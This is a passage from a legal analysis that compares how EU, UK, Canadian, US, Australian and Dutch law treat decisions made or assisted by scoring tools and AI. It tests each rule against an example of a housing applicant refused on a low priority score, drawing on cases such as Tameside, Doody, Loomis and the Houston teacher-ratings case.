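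Under the Canadian directive, the department gives notice before the decision and a meaningful explanation afterwards, depending on the impact level. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision. The affected person still gets the notice and explanation because the system assisted, whereas under Article 22 of the GDPR she could lose her special rights because a human made the decision.

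The directive requires departments to tell people about any recourse available to them, but it does not create a new appeal. It is government policy rather than a statute, so a person cannot enforce it as directly as a right enacted by Parliament. It does not bind provinces or cities, which run most of Canada's social housing.

### Private companies in California and Colorado

California's privacy agency adopted regulations in 2025 on technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. The regulations define substantial replacement as using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. That definition is narrower than the phrase itself, which could be read to include decisions in which a person still plays some part. Companies that already use the technology for significant decisions, including decisions about housing, loans and jobs, must comply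 by 1 January 2027.

Under the Californian rules, human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This is close to the UK's test of meaningful involvement. An earlier draft would also have covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, but the agency removed that wording before adopting the rules. The adopted rules would not help a housing applicant whose officer had read the whole file.

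The company must notify a person whose case is covered before it uses the technology, and she can ask how the technology worked and how the company used the output in her case. She can often opt out, but the company need not offer this if it lets her appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. California's general privacy statute separately lets her correct inaccurate data. The rules apply to larger private businesses, not public housing offices.

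California's employment discrimination rules, in force since October 2025, cover systems that merely facilitate a human decision. They require employers to keep the relevant data for four years, which could help a rejected job applicant prove discrimination. They do not require employers to tell applicants that they used such a system.

Colorado originally chose a much lower threshold. Its 2024 AI law would have covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in an important decision, but the legislature postponed it and then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement applies from 1 January 2027 to automated technology that companies use to "materially influence" decisions about matters such as housing, credit and employment. A score or ranking can count as material influence even if a person makes the final decision, but a trivial contribution does not.

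The new law drops many of the old law's requirements for companies, such as regular impact assessments, but keeps individual rights. A company must tell people that it uses the technology. After an adverse decision, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's role in it. The person can correct wrong data and ask for human review and reconsideration, which few other laws offer when a human made the original decision. However, the company has to provide the review only as far as is commercially reasonable. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so a person whose request the company ignores cannot sue under it.

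### Australian privacy policies

Australia's rule applies broadly but gives the affected person very little. From 10 December 2026, an amendment to the Privacy Act requires federal agencies and most larger businesses to describe certain uses of computer programs in their privacy policies. The duty applies if a program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it. A program that gives an officer a priority score would very probably be covered.

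The policy must list the kinds of personal information and decisions involved, and distinguish decisions that a program makes alone from those it helps with. It does not have to mention any particular person, so the housing applicant could learn that the office uses scores in priority decisions, but not that it had scored her, what the score was or whether it mattered. She would also have to think to read the privacy policy, which few people do after a refusal. The amendment does not require an explanation of her case or a human review, though existing privacy law lets her ask for access to her data and for corrections.

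### The housing refusal under each law

The triggers differ mainly in what she would have to find out. California's depends on what the officer did during the four minutes, and the office holds most of that evidence. Colorado's depends on influence. If a court wanted proof of influence in her case alone, that would be as difficult as it was in the earlier calculations, but it would be easier if the court accepted evidence of how officers normally use the score. The Canadian trigger and Article 26(11) of the AI Act require only that a system assisted with the decision, which a single entry in her file could prove.

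The table applies each law's trigger to her refusal as if that law covered her housing office and was already in force.

| Law | Trigger | Does her refusal meet it? | What she gets | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decision "on the basis of the output" | Probably; less certain if this means "mainly" | Explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Correction, human review |
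| AI Act, Article 26(11) | System makes or assists in making the decision | Yes | Notice | Explanation, correction, human review |
| EU Platform Work Directive | System takes or supports the decision | Yes | Explanation, review, correction of a decision that infringed her rights | Little, but it protects only platform workers |
| France, Article L311-3-1 | Decision "on the basis of" algorithmic processing | Very probably | Notice; on request, the system's contribution, her data and the weights | Human review, though general law lets her ask for reconsideration |
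| Canada's federal directive | System assists or replaces human judgment | Yes | Notice and explanation, depending on the impact level; information about existing recourse | A new right to review |
| California's privacy rules | System replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Only if the officer's review fell short | Notice, information about how the output was used, and an opt-out or human appeal in many cases | Everything, if the officer reviewed the file properly |
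| Colorado's 2026 law | System materially influences the decision | Probably | Notice, explanation, correction, human review where commercially reasonable | A right to sue under the law |
| Australia's privacy amendment | Program does something "substantially and directly related" to the decision | Very probably | A general description in the privacy policy | Individual notice, explanation, human review |

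## Administrative law on officials who rely on advisers

Most of the laws in the table would give the housing applicant some information about the score but no way to overturn the refusal. General administrative law can do more for her if a public body made the decision. It applies whether or not a computer was involved, and it has long dealt with officials who rely on inspectors, doctors, colleagues and other departments. Kazim and Tomlinson think several of its rules could also be used against officials who defer to software, though when they wrote in 2023 the courts had not yet used them that way.

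An official may take advice and agree with it. In *Costain Homes Ltd and another v Secretary of State for the Environment*, reported in Estates Gazette, the judge observed that a planning inspector's report to a minister is only a report. The minister still has to decide, but may read the report and accept all of it. An applicant challenging a decision therefore has to show a legal fault in how the officer relied on the AI score, not just that the officer followed it.

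### Handing the decision to someone else

When Parliament gives a power to one person, that person generally cannot pass it on without legal authority. In *Carltona*, decided in 1943, an official had requisitioned a food company's factory for the war effort, and the company objected that the minister, who held the power, had never considered the matter. The Court of Appeal rejected the objection because ministers' functions are "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them" (quoted in FTB Chambers' *Government Powers*, 2020). The official's decision counts as the minister's own, and the minister answers to Parliament for it. Six years later, in *Lewisham Borough Council v Roberts*, Jenkins J denied that this was delegation at all, since a minister can only act through the department's officials.

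It is doubtful whether a minister could act through software in the same way. The number of cases is an argument for allowing it. But Lord Greene, who gave the main judgment in *Carltona*, also relied on the minister having to answer to Parliament for giving important work to an official too junior to do it competently, and that idea is hard to apply to a program. Parliament also does not seem to have assumed that *Carltona* covers computers. The Social Security Act 1998 expressly allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. In 2017 a tax tribunal held that a computer could not impose a penalty that the statute required an officer to impose, and in 2020 Parliament passed retrospective legislation to let the tax authority use computers for such tasks.

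If the housing office belongs to an English council, it cannot rely on *Carltona*, because the principle covers central government. The Local Government Act 1972 lets councils pass their functions to a committee, an officer or another council, but does not mention software, so if the tool really made the decision, the refusal was probably unlawful.

The office will reply that the officer made the decision. Crick (2026), a UK government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, warns in *Human rights in the loop* that having a human in the loop can mask a de facto delegation. The applicant would have to prove much the same facts about what happened in the four minutes as she would under Article 22. But success would bring her more in judicial review, because she would have shown that the refusal itself was unlawful, whereas under the UK's data protection rules she would get the safeguards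 in Article 22C.

### Treating someone else's view as final

An official can personally sign a decision that someone else has in effect made. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig for gravel on good farmland, and the Minister of Housing refused its planning appeal because the Minister of Agriculture maintained his objection. In his decision letter, the housing minister explained that he released such land for mineral working only if the Minister of Agriculture was not opposed. The High Court set the refusal aside. The housing minister could have given the objection great weight, but by treating it as a veto he had in effect let the Minister of Agriculture decide the appeal.

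Courts have applied the same rule, usually called the rule against dictation, to council housing. In a case against Port Talbot council, reported in 1988, a housing officer gave a councillor a house under pressure from a committee chairman. The court set the allocation aside, partly because the officer had not made an independent decision.

Nobody pressed the minister in *Lavender*. His mistake was to bind himself in advance to accept another person's answer. A screen that shows "low priority" does not put pressure on an officer as a chairman can, but the housing office would make the same mistake as the minister if its software did not let officers enter "priority" for an applicant with a low score, or if a manager had told staff never to depart from the score. The applicant's case would be weaker if officers could depart from the score with a manager's approval, because the council could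 then still reach a different answer, even if it seldom did.

The minister in *Lavender* explained his reasoning in his letter, which made the case easy. The letter to the housing applicant leaves out the score, so she would need the instructions to staff or the software's settings as evidence. These are the same for every case, so they may be easier to prove than what an individual officer was thinking.

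### Following a rule too rigidly

A public body with a discretion may adopt a policy for using it, but must not apply the policy so rigidly that it ignores exceptional cases. Lawyers call such rigidity fettering the discretion. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, a gas company had spent millions of pounds on cylinders that cost about £20 each and applied for investment grants, but the government's policy was to refuse grants for any item that cost less than £25. The House of Lords held that a department may have a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, provided it is willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. The company lost because the officials had listened to its case.

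A scoring tool resembles a policy because it gives the same answer whenever the relevant facts are the same. The housing office can legitimately want that consistency. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a UK Supreme Court judge, lists consistency among the benefits of automated decisions, since no official could check each decision against all the earlier ones. A department that has never made an exception to its policy may still have acted lawfully, so even an override rate of zero would not prove that the housing office had fettered its discretion.

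Kazim and Tomlinson put the official who follows a system's prompt without reflection under this heading, citing *Lavender*. The two grounds overlap, but *British Oxygen* suits the applicant better if the office allows exceptions on paper. She could ask whether anyone with the power to make an exception had considered her medical letter.

This is harder with a score than with a policy. British Oxygen knew about the £25 limit and could explain why it should not apply to cylinders. The housing applicant does not know how the tool calculates her score, and if the tool learned patterns from old cases, the officer may not know either. Neither of them can then easily tell whether the tool has already counted the medical letter. An officer who assumes that the score covers everything may give the letter no weight without ever having decided that it was unimportant.

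She can improve her position by resending the letter and asking the office for an exception. If the office answers that her score has not changed, without discussing the letter, she has good evidence that nobody was willing to listen.

### Finding out too little

The fourth ground, the duty to inquire, comes from *Tameside*, a 1976 dispute about schools. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools and had little time to select pupils for them. As Huq recounts, teachers had threatened not to cooperate, and the Secretary of State ordered the council to carry out an earlier plan for comprehensive schools. He could lawfully do so only if the council was acting unreasonably. He knew about the threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock asked whether the Secretary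 of State had put the right question to himself and taken "reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information" needed to answer it.

Courts had become much more willing to examine such decisions since the war. In *Carltona*, Lord Greene had said that courts had no power to inquire whether a requisition was reasonable, according to the case summary *Ministers May Act through Civil Servants*.

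The duty still has narrow limits. The leading account of them is the High Court's judgment in *Plantagenet Alliance Ltd -v- The Secretary of State for Justice & Others* (2014). In that case, a company representing some of King Richard III's distant relatives wanted the government to consult the public before his skeleton was reburied in Leicester Cathedral. It argued that the minister did not know enough to decide without a consultation.

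The court first established what the minister knew, including the views of the Queen and the Church of England and the strong feelings in Leicester and York. It then considered whether a reasonable minister with that knowledge could have gone ahead without finding out more. The company lost because it could not name any significant fact he lacked. Missing information makes a decision unlawful only if it is of such "importance, or centrality" that deciding without it is irrational.

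The court also warned against using *Tameside* to bring in a duty to consult "by the back door". The housing applicant therefore cannot rely on *Tameside* just because nobody telephoned her. She has to identify a fact that the officer needed and could reasonably have found out.

Her medical letter helps her case if the office is in England. The Housing Act 1996 requires councils to give reasonable preference to people who need to move on medical or welfare grounds, so evidence of that need is clearly relevant. If the officer never opened the letter, her most natural complaint is that the officer failed to consider relevant evidence already in the file. The duty to inquire would matter more if the letter left an important question open, for example by mentioning that she struggles with stairs but not how severely. An officer who had read it might have been required to ask. The tool's "low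 priority" rating would not settle that question unless the tool had information about her health that the officer lacked.

### What the decision-maker has to know personally

Officials, especially ministers, often receive a summary instead of the whole file. Courts have had to decide what happens if the summary leaves something out.

*Peko-Wallsend*, decided by Australia's High Court in 1986, concerned land that a commissioner had recommended granting to Aboriginal owners. The mining company Peko-Wallsend had told earlier ministers that the commissioner's report greatly understated what it would lose, because the land contained a valuable uranium deposit. The department's briefing for a new minister did not mention this, and he approved the grant. The court held that he had failed to consider something he was required to consider. A minister may rely on a departmental summary, but if it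 omits a material fact that is not trivial, the minister has not taken that fact into account.

The English Court of Appeal used this ruling in 2005, in a case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava. A leading expert, Professor Ernst, had published an analysis of the evidence and opposed the ban. Casemine's *National Association of Health Stores v Department of Health* explains that the lower court had treated ministers as knowing whatever the responsible civil servants knew. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because *Carltona* lets an official decide for a minister but does not mean the minister knows what the official knows. Ministers need to know the important facts but not every detail, and the court upheld the ban because the minister who signed the main order had been told that Ernst objected and broadly why.

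Housing officers may likewise know less about the tool than their colleagues do. Suppose the supplier told the project team that the tool ignores attached documents, but nobody told the officers. If an applicant challenged a decision, the office could not easily defend it by saying that someone on its staff knew. Both rulings concerned ministers, who decide few cases and have staff to brief them, so a court might expect less of a junior officer's briefing. Still, one sentence on the screen would be enough to tell officers that the score doesn't take medical letters into account.

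A later case concerned the UK government's 2021 strategy for cutting carbon emissions. Officials had calculated that the policies whose effects they could quantify would deliver about 95% of the cuts needed for one of the legal targets, but they did not tell the minister how much each policy contributed. Local Government Lawyer's *Government Net Zero Strategy in breach of Climate Change Act* (2022) reports that the High Court found the strategy unlawful because the minister lacked information he needed. Without the breakdown, he could not judge how likely the government was to achieve the total.

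A priority score is also a total without a breakdown. The comparison helps the applicant only partly, because the climate legislation required the minister to be satisfied about a target that affected the whole country. A court is unlikely to demand a table of weights for every housing application, but it might well expect an officer to know whether the score covers the one fact the case depends on.

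### The Dutch duty to check advice

Dutch law states the duty more directly. Under Article 3:9 of the General Administrative Law Act, an authority that bases a decision on an adviser's investigation must satisfy itself that the adviser carried it out with care. The Act defines an adviser as a person or body that is legally charged with advising the authority and does not work under its responsibility. A council's own scoring tool does not fit that definition. But Article 3:2 requires authorities to gather the necessary facts in every case, and Dutch courts have used it to require a similar check of other expert advice.

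The advice is assessed on whether the adviser worked carefully, whether the reasoning is understandable and whether the conclusion follows from it. If the affected person gives concrete reasons to doubt any of these points, the authority has to explain why it still accepts the advice and, if necessary, ask the adviser to respond. In practice, people often need their own expert to raise enough doubt.

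The housing applicant could challenge the decision more easily under the Dutch approach than under *Plantagenet Alliance*. Her English claim fails if a reasonable officer could have been satisfied with the information available. A Dutch authority must have checked the reasoning behind the advice, and a bare "low priority" contains none. If she pointed out that the score seemed to ignore her letter, the office would need an answer from someone who understood the tool. It would not be enough for staff to run the tool again and report the same score.

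### Huq and Craig on checking the system itself

*Tameside* concerned facts about a particular dispute. In December 2026, Huq argued that when AI materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry should also cover the system's suitability and reliability. How much an authority must find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily it relied on the advice.

An accurate prediction can still be unsuitable for the decision at hand. A tool may predict very accurately how long applicants will stay on the waiting list, but that prediction is unsuitable for deciding who needs a home most. Kazim and Tomlinson argue that an official who relies on a tool's output for a decision it was never meant to support may be taking an irrelevant matter into account or making an error of fact.

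Huq argues that courts need no new test for this. They already ask what information a rational decision required, and if an authority relies substantially on a recommendation, facts about the system that produced it can become central. Paul Craig, whose textbook *Administrative Law* Huq cites, doubts that the courts' usual standard of unreasonableness, known as *Wednesbury* after a 1948 case, is strict enough for AI. He thinks the duty to inquire should be more demanding when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer scrutiny where it threatens fundamental rights or other important interests.

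Three imaginary councils show where the two positions would lead to different results. The first bought its housing tool without asking for any test results, and its officers nearly always follow it. It could lose under the usual standard. The second relied on the supplier's brochure, which claims the tool agreed with experienced officers in 90% of past cases. It has a fair chance under the usual standard, because a reasonable authority might think 90% was good enough. Under Craig's approach, a court could press the council on which applicants were in the other 10%, and whether they included people with medical needs. The third tested the tool on its own old files, found that it did badly with medical evidence, and warned its officers. It should win under either approach.

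The disagreement matters because many real authorities are probably in the second council's position. An unsuccessful challenge to cuts in pharmacy funding supports Craig's doubts about the present standard. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal (2018), pharmacists' representatives complained that the government had relied on poor data, and their lawyers told the Court of Appeal that the minister had "failed to inform himself adequately". The court upheld the cuts. An applicant who proves only that a tool rests on mediocre data may well fail too.

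The best English precedent for Huq's conclusion rests on a different duty, the Equality Act 2010's requirement that public bodies have due regard to equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty in using live facial recognition, because the force had never satisfied itself, directly or through independent checks, that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. The supplier regarded details of its training data as commercially confidential, but the court held that this did not excuse the police. A housing office has the same duty, which also covers disability, so an applicant with a medical condition could use the ruling without waiting for courts to accept Huq's reading of *Tameside*.

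Huq is right that the existing test can cover facts about a system. But judges give authorities so much freedom to choose their inquiries that it is harder to see why they would become much stricter without changing the standard. A court could most easily be stricter under the existing test where the system affects something as important as a home and the authority has not tested the system.

### Whether an officer or a computer decided

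Courts in Canada and Australia have had to deal with computers in the decision process more directly, and their rulings point in different directions.

Canada's immigration department uses a tool called Chinook, which displays information from many applications so that officers can work through them faster. In *Haghshenas*, a 2023 Federal Court case, an officer at the embassy in Turkey had refused a man a work permit because the officer was not satisfied that the man would leave Canada at the end of his stay. The man argued that Chinook was a form of AI and that fairness entitled him to know how the officer had used it. He also argued that a decision made with Chinook could not be reasonable without an explanation of how machine learning had replaced human input.

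The judge accepted that AI had helped to assemble the material but found that an officer had made the decision. He called the use of AI "irrelevant" for that reason, and because judicial review concerns whether the procedure was fair and the decision reasonable (quoted in Falco, 2025, *Decisions made by AI*). Falco, a Canadian litigation lawyer, notes that no request for the data behind such tools had succeeded by May 2025, but he expects one to succeed eventually.

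The ruling is sensible if it means that using software does not make an otherwise sound decision unlawful, but it is too broad as a general rule about AI advice. An officer who never read the application and one who studied it would both have "made" the decision, and the tool's role may be the only evidence that distinguishes them. *Haghshenas* is also a weak precedent for the housing office. The immigration department says that Chinook does not use AI to decide anything, and the applicant complained only in general terms, without showing that the tool had recommended a refusal. A priority score is a recommendation, and the housing applicant can point to a particular letter that the score may not reflect.

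The Australian case depended on the official's state of mind. In 2014 an official at the Australian Taxation Office used a computer template to write to a taxpayer, Mr Pintarich. The letter appeared to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000 to settle his tax debt and the interest on it. He borrowed money and paid. The tax office later demanded more interest, saying that the official had never decided to waive it.

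In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion as well as an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but the official had not reached the conclusion it stated. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to technology and that people should be able to rely on what an authority tells them, even if a machine produced the words.

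The majority's test could help the housing applicant if the officer had not thought about her case. The refusal would then arguably not be a decision, and the office would still have to decide her application. But an officer who saw the score and chose to refuse did reach a conclusion, however little thought went into it, so the test would help her only in extreme cases. The test would also hurt people who receive good news. If the tool drafted a letter granting her priority and an officer sent it by mistake, the office could later tell her that nobody had made that decision. Some Australian rights to judicial review also depend on there being a decision, so a person harmed by a fully automated result might have nothing to challenge.

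### Where the comparison with a human adviser fails

The older rules work partly because officials can question their advisers. If a doctor advises that an applicant does not need a ground-floor flat, the housing officer can call and ask whether the doctor saw the latest hospital letter. A scoring tool cannot answer that question, and although a language model can, it writes a new answer each time, and its explanation for recommending refusal may not describe what produced the recommendation. The officer would have to check another way, perhaps by running the tool with and without the letter.

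Human advice was not always open to questioning either. In *Bushell* (1980), an inspector refused to let objectors to two planned motorways cross-examine a government witness about the department's method of forecasting traffic. The department later changed its method, but the minister would not reopen the inquiry. The House of Lords upheld the schemes. The majority treated the forecasting method as government policy, unsuitable for debate at a local inquiry. An authority could make the same argument about a scoring model. The argument should be less persuasive when a housing applicant challenges her score, because the score is a judgment about her, whereas the forecasts concerned the national need for roads.

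Lord Sales also expects AI to strain court procedure. Judges in judicial review usually decide on written evidence, without cross-examination or experts. He thinks that if the parties dispute how an algorithm works, judges may have to hear experts from both sides. That will be slow, and it will cost more than an applicant with a housing claim can usually afford.

The other large difference is that a system repeats its mistakes. Suppose a housing office receives 2,000 applications a year, 300 of them with a medical letter. If one of its ten officers ignores such letters, about 30 applicants suffer, and colleagues may notice the officer's unusual refusals. If the tool that all ten officers use ignores the letters, all 300 applicants receive a score that leaves out their medical evidence, and no officer's results stand out. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation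 of AI* (2026) warns that harm from AI can happen "at a huge scale and very quickly" for this reason.

Repetition also strengthens the argument for making authorities test their systems. *Tameside* requires only reasonable steps, and what is reasonable depends partly on the effort involved. Checking a doctor's advice helps with one application, but if the housing office had two officers reassess 50 old files with medical letters, without seeing the scores, it could probably find the fault in a few days and protect all 300 applicants. An office that skipped such an easy check would have difficulty explaining why, even under the ordinary *Wednesbury* standard.

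The applicant cannot see other people's cases in this way. Lord Sales notes that bias in an opaque system may be very hard to detect until the system has produced enough decisions to show a pattern. In England, claims for judicial review must normally start promptly and within three months at the latest. By the time anyone notices the pattern, many of the 300 will be too late to bring a claim.

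## The right to see the advice and answer it

The housing applicant cannot say what is wrong with a score she has never seen. Data protection law lets her ask for it, but she must first suspect that it exists, and by then the office has usually refused her. The rules of fair procedure apply before the office decides. If a public body decides against someone based on material she had no chance to answer, the decision may be unlawful even though a person made it.

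### Adverse material before the decision

The leading English case is *Doody* (1993), brought by four prisoners serving mandatory life sentences for murder. The Home Secretary decided how long each had to serve for punishment and deterrence, after the trial judge and the Lord Chief Justice recommended a period. He did not tell the prisoners what the judges had advised. The House of Lords held that he had to disclose the advice and let the prisoners respond before he decided. Lord Mustill reasoned that people can rarely make useful representations without knowing what counts against them, so fairness will very often require the decision-maker to give them "the gist of the case".

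The judges in *Doody* only advised the Home Secretary, who was free to disagree. A housing office therefore cannot justify keeping a score secret just by pointing out that an officer made the final decision. That fact could, however, defeat the applicant's claim under Article 22 of the GDPR.

The office might reply that she was asking for something new, whereas the prisoners' liberty was at stake. Courts have sometimes given applicants less protection. But in 1996 the Court of Appeal ruled for the businessmen Mohamed and Ali Fayed after the Home Secretary had refused them citizenship without explanation. By statute, he did not have to give reasons. The court held that he still had to tell them his concerns before refusing them, so that they could respond.

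Australian law developed along similar lines. In *Kioa v West* (1985), an official recommended deporting a Tongan man who had overstayed his visa. The official wrote that the man's involvement with other people trying to get round the immigration laws was a cause for concern, but nobody had raised this with him. The High Court set the deportation order aside. Justice Brennan held that people should ordinarily have a chance to deal with adverse information that is "credible, relevant and significant" to the decision.

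A decision-maker cannot avoid this duty by saying afterwards that the information made no difference. In *VEAL* (2005), a tribunal received a letter containing allegations against an asylum seeker, rejected his claim and said that it had given the letter no weight. The High Court held that the tribunal should have told him the substance of the allegations, because the duty depends on how significant the information looks before the decision. If the same rule applied to the housing applicant, she would not have to prove that the score changed the result.

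### In full, in substance or not at all

Authorities do not have to show people everything their staff write. In *Bushell*, the motorway case, Lord Diplock accepted that a minister could draw on his own department's expertise after a public inquiry without giving objectors another chance to comment. An Australian court held in *Alphaone* (1994) that decision-makers need not reveal their provisional views, but must warn people of any adverse conclusion that is not obvious from the known material.

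The housing office could compare the score to a colleague's draft note, which is a fair comparison if the tool only adds up points from the application form under published rules. The comparison fails if the tool also uses an income record from another agency or compares the applicant with thousands of earlier ones, because she could not have found either by rereading her form. Even without new data, "low priority" may be a surprising conclusion about someone whose doctor has written in support of her.

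Decision-makers must usually disclose the substance of what they were told. In *VEAL*, the asylum seeker was entitled to know the allegations but not to see the letter containing them, whose author had asked for confidentiality. The housing applicant would probably need the score, the data about her that produced it and the main reasons it was low, but not the supplier's manual.

Fairness sometimes requires disclosing more than the substance of the advice. NICE, the body that advises the English health service on which treatments are worth their cost, restricted an Alzheimer's drug partly on the basis of a spreadsheet model. It gave the manufacturer, Eisai, a copy that could be read but not run. In 2008 the Court of Appeal held that fairness required a working version, because Eisai could not properly test the model without changing its assumptions. An applicant for a flat is unlikely to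 get as much access, since Eisai was a formal consultee with its own experts and the guidance affected patients across the country.

### Reasons after the decision

English common law has no general duty to give reasons, but courts often find one where fairness or a statute requires it. In *Doody* the Home Secretary had to explain any departure from the judges' advice, since a prisoner could not otherwise tell whether he had grounds for a challenge. A duty to explain departures is less useful to someone facing AI advice, who most needs an explanation when the officer agreed with the AI's score.

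Housing legislation helps her more. Under the Housing Act 1996, an English council's allocation scheme must let applicants ask what the council has decided about the facts of their case, request a review of that decision and learn the grounds for the outcome of the review. If the tool recorded the wrong income, she could find the error this way without mentioning AI.

Courts are also wary of reasons first given after a case has begun. In *Ermakov* (1995), Westminster council gave a homeless man one reason for its decision, and its housing officer later gave the court a different one. The Court of Appeal refused to uphold the decision on the new reason. An officer whose decision letter refers only to the score would therefore have trouble adding later that the medical letter was unconvincing.

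### A secret score in a Wisconsin sentence

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, and he scored as high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the scores when he ruled out probation and imposed sentences that included six years in prison. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this breached due process, the US constitution's guarantee of fair procedure, because he could not check whether the scores were accurate.

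The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It distinguished his case from an earlier one in which a judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on a report that the defence never saw. Loomis had the same copy of the assessment as the judge. It listed 21 questions and answers about matters such as his past arrests, so he could correct a wrong answer or argue that other evidence contradicted the scores. However, he could not find out how much each answer counted towards the scores.

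The court limited how judges may use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the scores may not be the determining factor in whether a person can be supervised safely outside prison. Judges must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report with COMPAS scores must also warn that:

- the method is secret;
- the scores describe groups, not individuals;
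- some studies suggest that the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody has validated it on Wisconsin's population, and it needs constant monitoring;
- its makers did not develop it for sentencing.

These limits are hard to apply. When the alternative to supervision is prison, asking whether someone can be supervised safely is much the same as asking whether to imprison him. The law professor Christopher Slobogin, quoted in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, said that a high score will make a minimum sentence much less likely, all else being equal. Chief Justice Roggensack tried to sharpen the rule by writing in a separate opinion that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, but a judge could follow a score in the same way and use either verb to describe it.

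The finding that the scores had not determined the sentence rested largely on the sentencing judge's statement, at a later hearing, that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without them. He may well have been right, since Loomis had a long record, but like the housing officer, he had already seen the scores and could only estimate what he would have done without them. The Australian court in *VEAL* did not treat a similar statement as decisive.

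Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result but called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS a significant problem. At the hearing, the judges had repeatedly asked how COMPAS worked and received few answers, and the court had refused a brief from Northpointe. The required warnings alert judges that scores can be wrong, but they do not help a defendant show that his own score is wrong.

### Scores that Houston's teachers could not check

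A year later, the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas took secrecy more seriously. Houston's school district rated teachers partly by how much their students' test results had improved compared with the state average. A private company, SAS, calculated the ratings with secret software. According to the court's ruling in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the district neither checked the ratings nor hired anyone to check them. Education Week (2017) noted that the district could not see how SAS calculated them either.

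The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. The teachers' contracts gave them a property interest in their jobs, which due process protects, so the district had to explain a dismissal in enough detail for a teacher to show any error. The court found that teachers could not do this. Even the union's expert, who had seen far more of the code than a teacher could, had failed to reproduce the scores.

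The scores also depended on one another. The district had told teachers that it could not correct one person's score without paying to rerun the analysis for everybody, which might change all the other scores. Loomis could at least check his own list of answers, but a teacher who wanted to verify her score would have needed other people's data as well as her own.

The court relied on a 1982 case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs after drug tests. The laboratory had destroyed their urine samples, so the controllers could not have them retested. Hearing about the laboratory's general methods and questioning its director had not been a fair substitute for retesting. For the same reason, the court thought general information about the scoring system was not enough for the teachers.

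The district argued that the score was only "one factor" in a dismissal hearing. The court said this "beggars belief", because the district's policy listed low scores as grounds for not renewing a contract and set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers rated ineffective. In practice, only 20% to 25% of those teachers left in each of the three years on record, so the district could have claimed a high override rate. Its written policies still showed that the score put jobs at risk.

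The union lost its other claims. The court accepted that a rational school district could use a "blunt" measure of teaching, and did not think the standard was too vague. It let the procedural due process claim go to trial, but the trial never took place because the district agreed in October 2017 to stop using the system and pay $237,000 in legal fees, as American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reported. The American Federation of Teachers, the union's national parent, said the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

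The ruling does not bind other courts, and someone applying for a benefit may have no property interest comparable to a teacher's contract. Its reasoning still helps the housing applicant more than *Loomis* does. If she can obtain instructions for officers to follow the score, she can answer the "one factor" defence without knowing what her own officer was thinking.

### The Dutch nitrogen software

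Dutch courts have dealt with the same problem through the duties of public authorities. Provinces had to use software called AERIUS to decide whether a farm or road could release more nitrogen near a protected nature area. The Raad van State's *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017), a ruling of the country's highest general administrative court, describes these decisions as partly automated. Officials issued the permits, but the software calculated how much nitrogen would land on each hectare and whether any room was left for it.

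The court worried that people who cannot see how such software reaches its results are not on an equal footing with the authority. It held that the authorities must publish the choices, data and assumptions behind AERIUS in full, in good time and without waiting for a request. People must be able to check them, or have an expert do so, and contest them with reasons. Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, criticised legal writers for ignoring this part of the ruling.

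The duty covered even partly automated decisions, so it applied no matter how carefully an official had reviewed the result. It also went further than a right to see one's own file. AERIUS was already on a public website with 190 factsheets, and anyone could enter a project and see the result. In 2018 the Dutch Supreme Court took the same approach when a homeowner disputed a computer-assisted tax valuation. The government has since asked the public, through Internetconsultatie.nl, whether the General Administrative Law Act should contain rules for algorithmic decisions.

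AERIUS models nitrogen with methods that experts can debate. A tool that has learned patterns from old housing files contains fewer deliberate choices, so publishing them would explain less. Publishing its source code would also explain less than publishing the code of a program that applies written rules, because the code of a machine-learning tool may show only how it was trained. In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give the foundation Civio the code of BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for discounted electricity. Experts can compare that code with the legal rules it is meant to apply.

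Judges who use AI advice have disclosure duties of their own. Under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, courts must give reasons and let the parties see and answer the relevant material. Dutch judges have tried out a language model that helps them write criminal verdicts. But Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, found no case law on what Article 6 requires when a judge uses such a system.

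### What makes an explanation answerable

In its 2025 Dun & Bradstreet ruling, the EU's Court of Justice said the main purpose of the GDPR's right to an explanation is to enable people to contest decisions. Two 2026 papers argue that the most common technical explanations serve this purpose badly.

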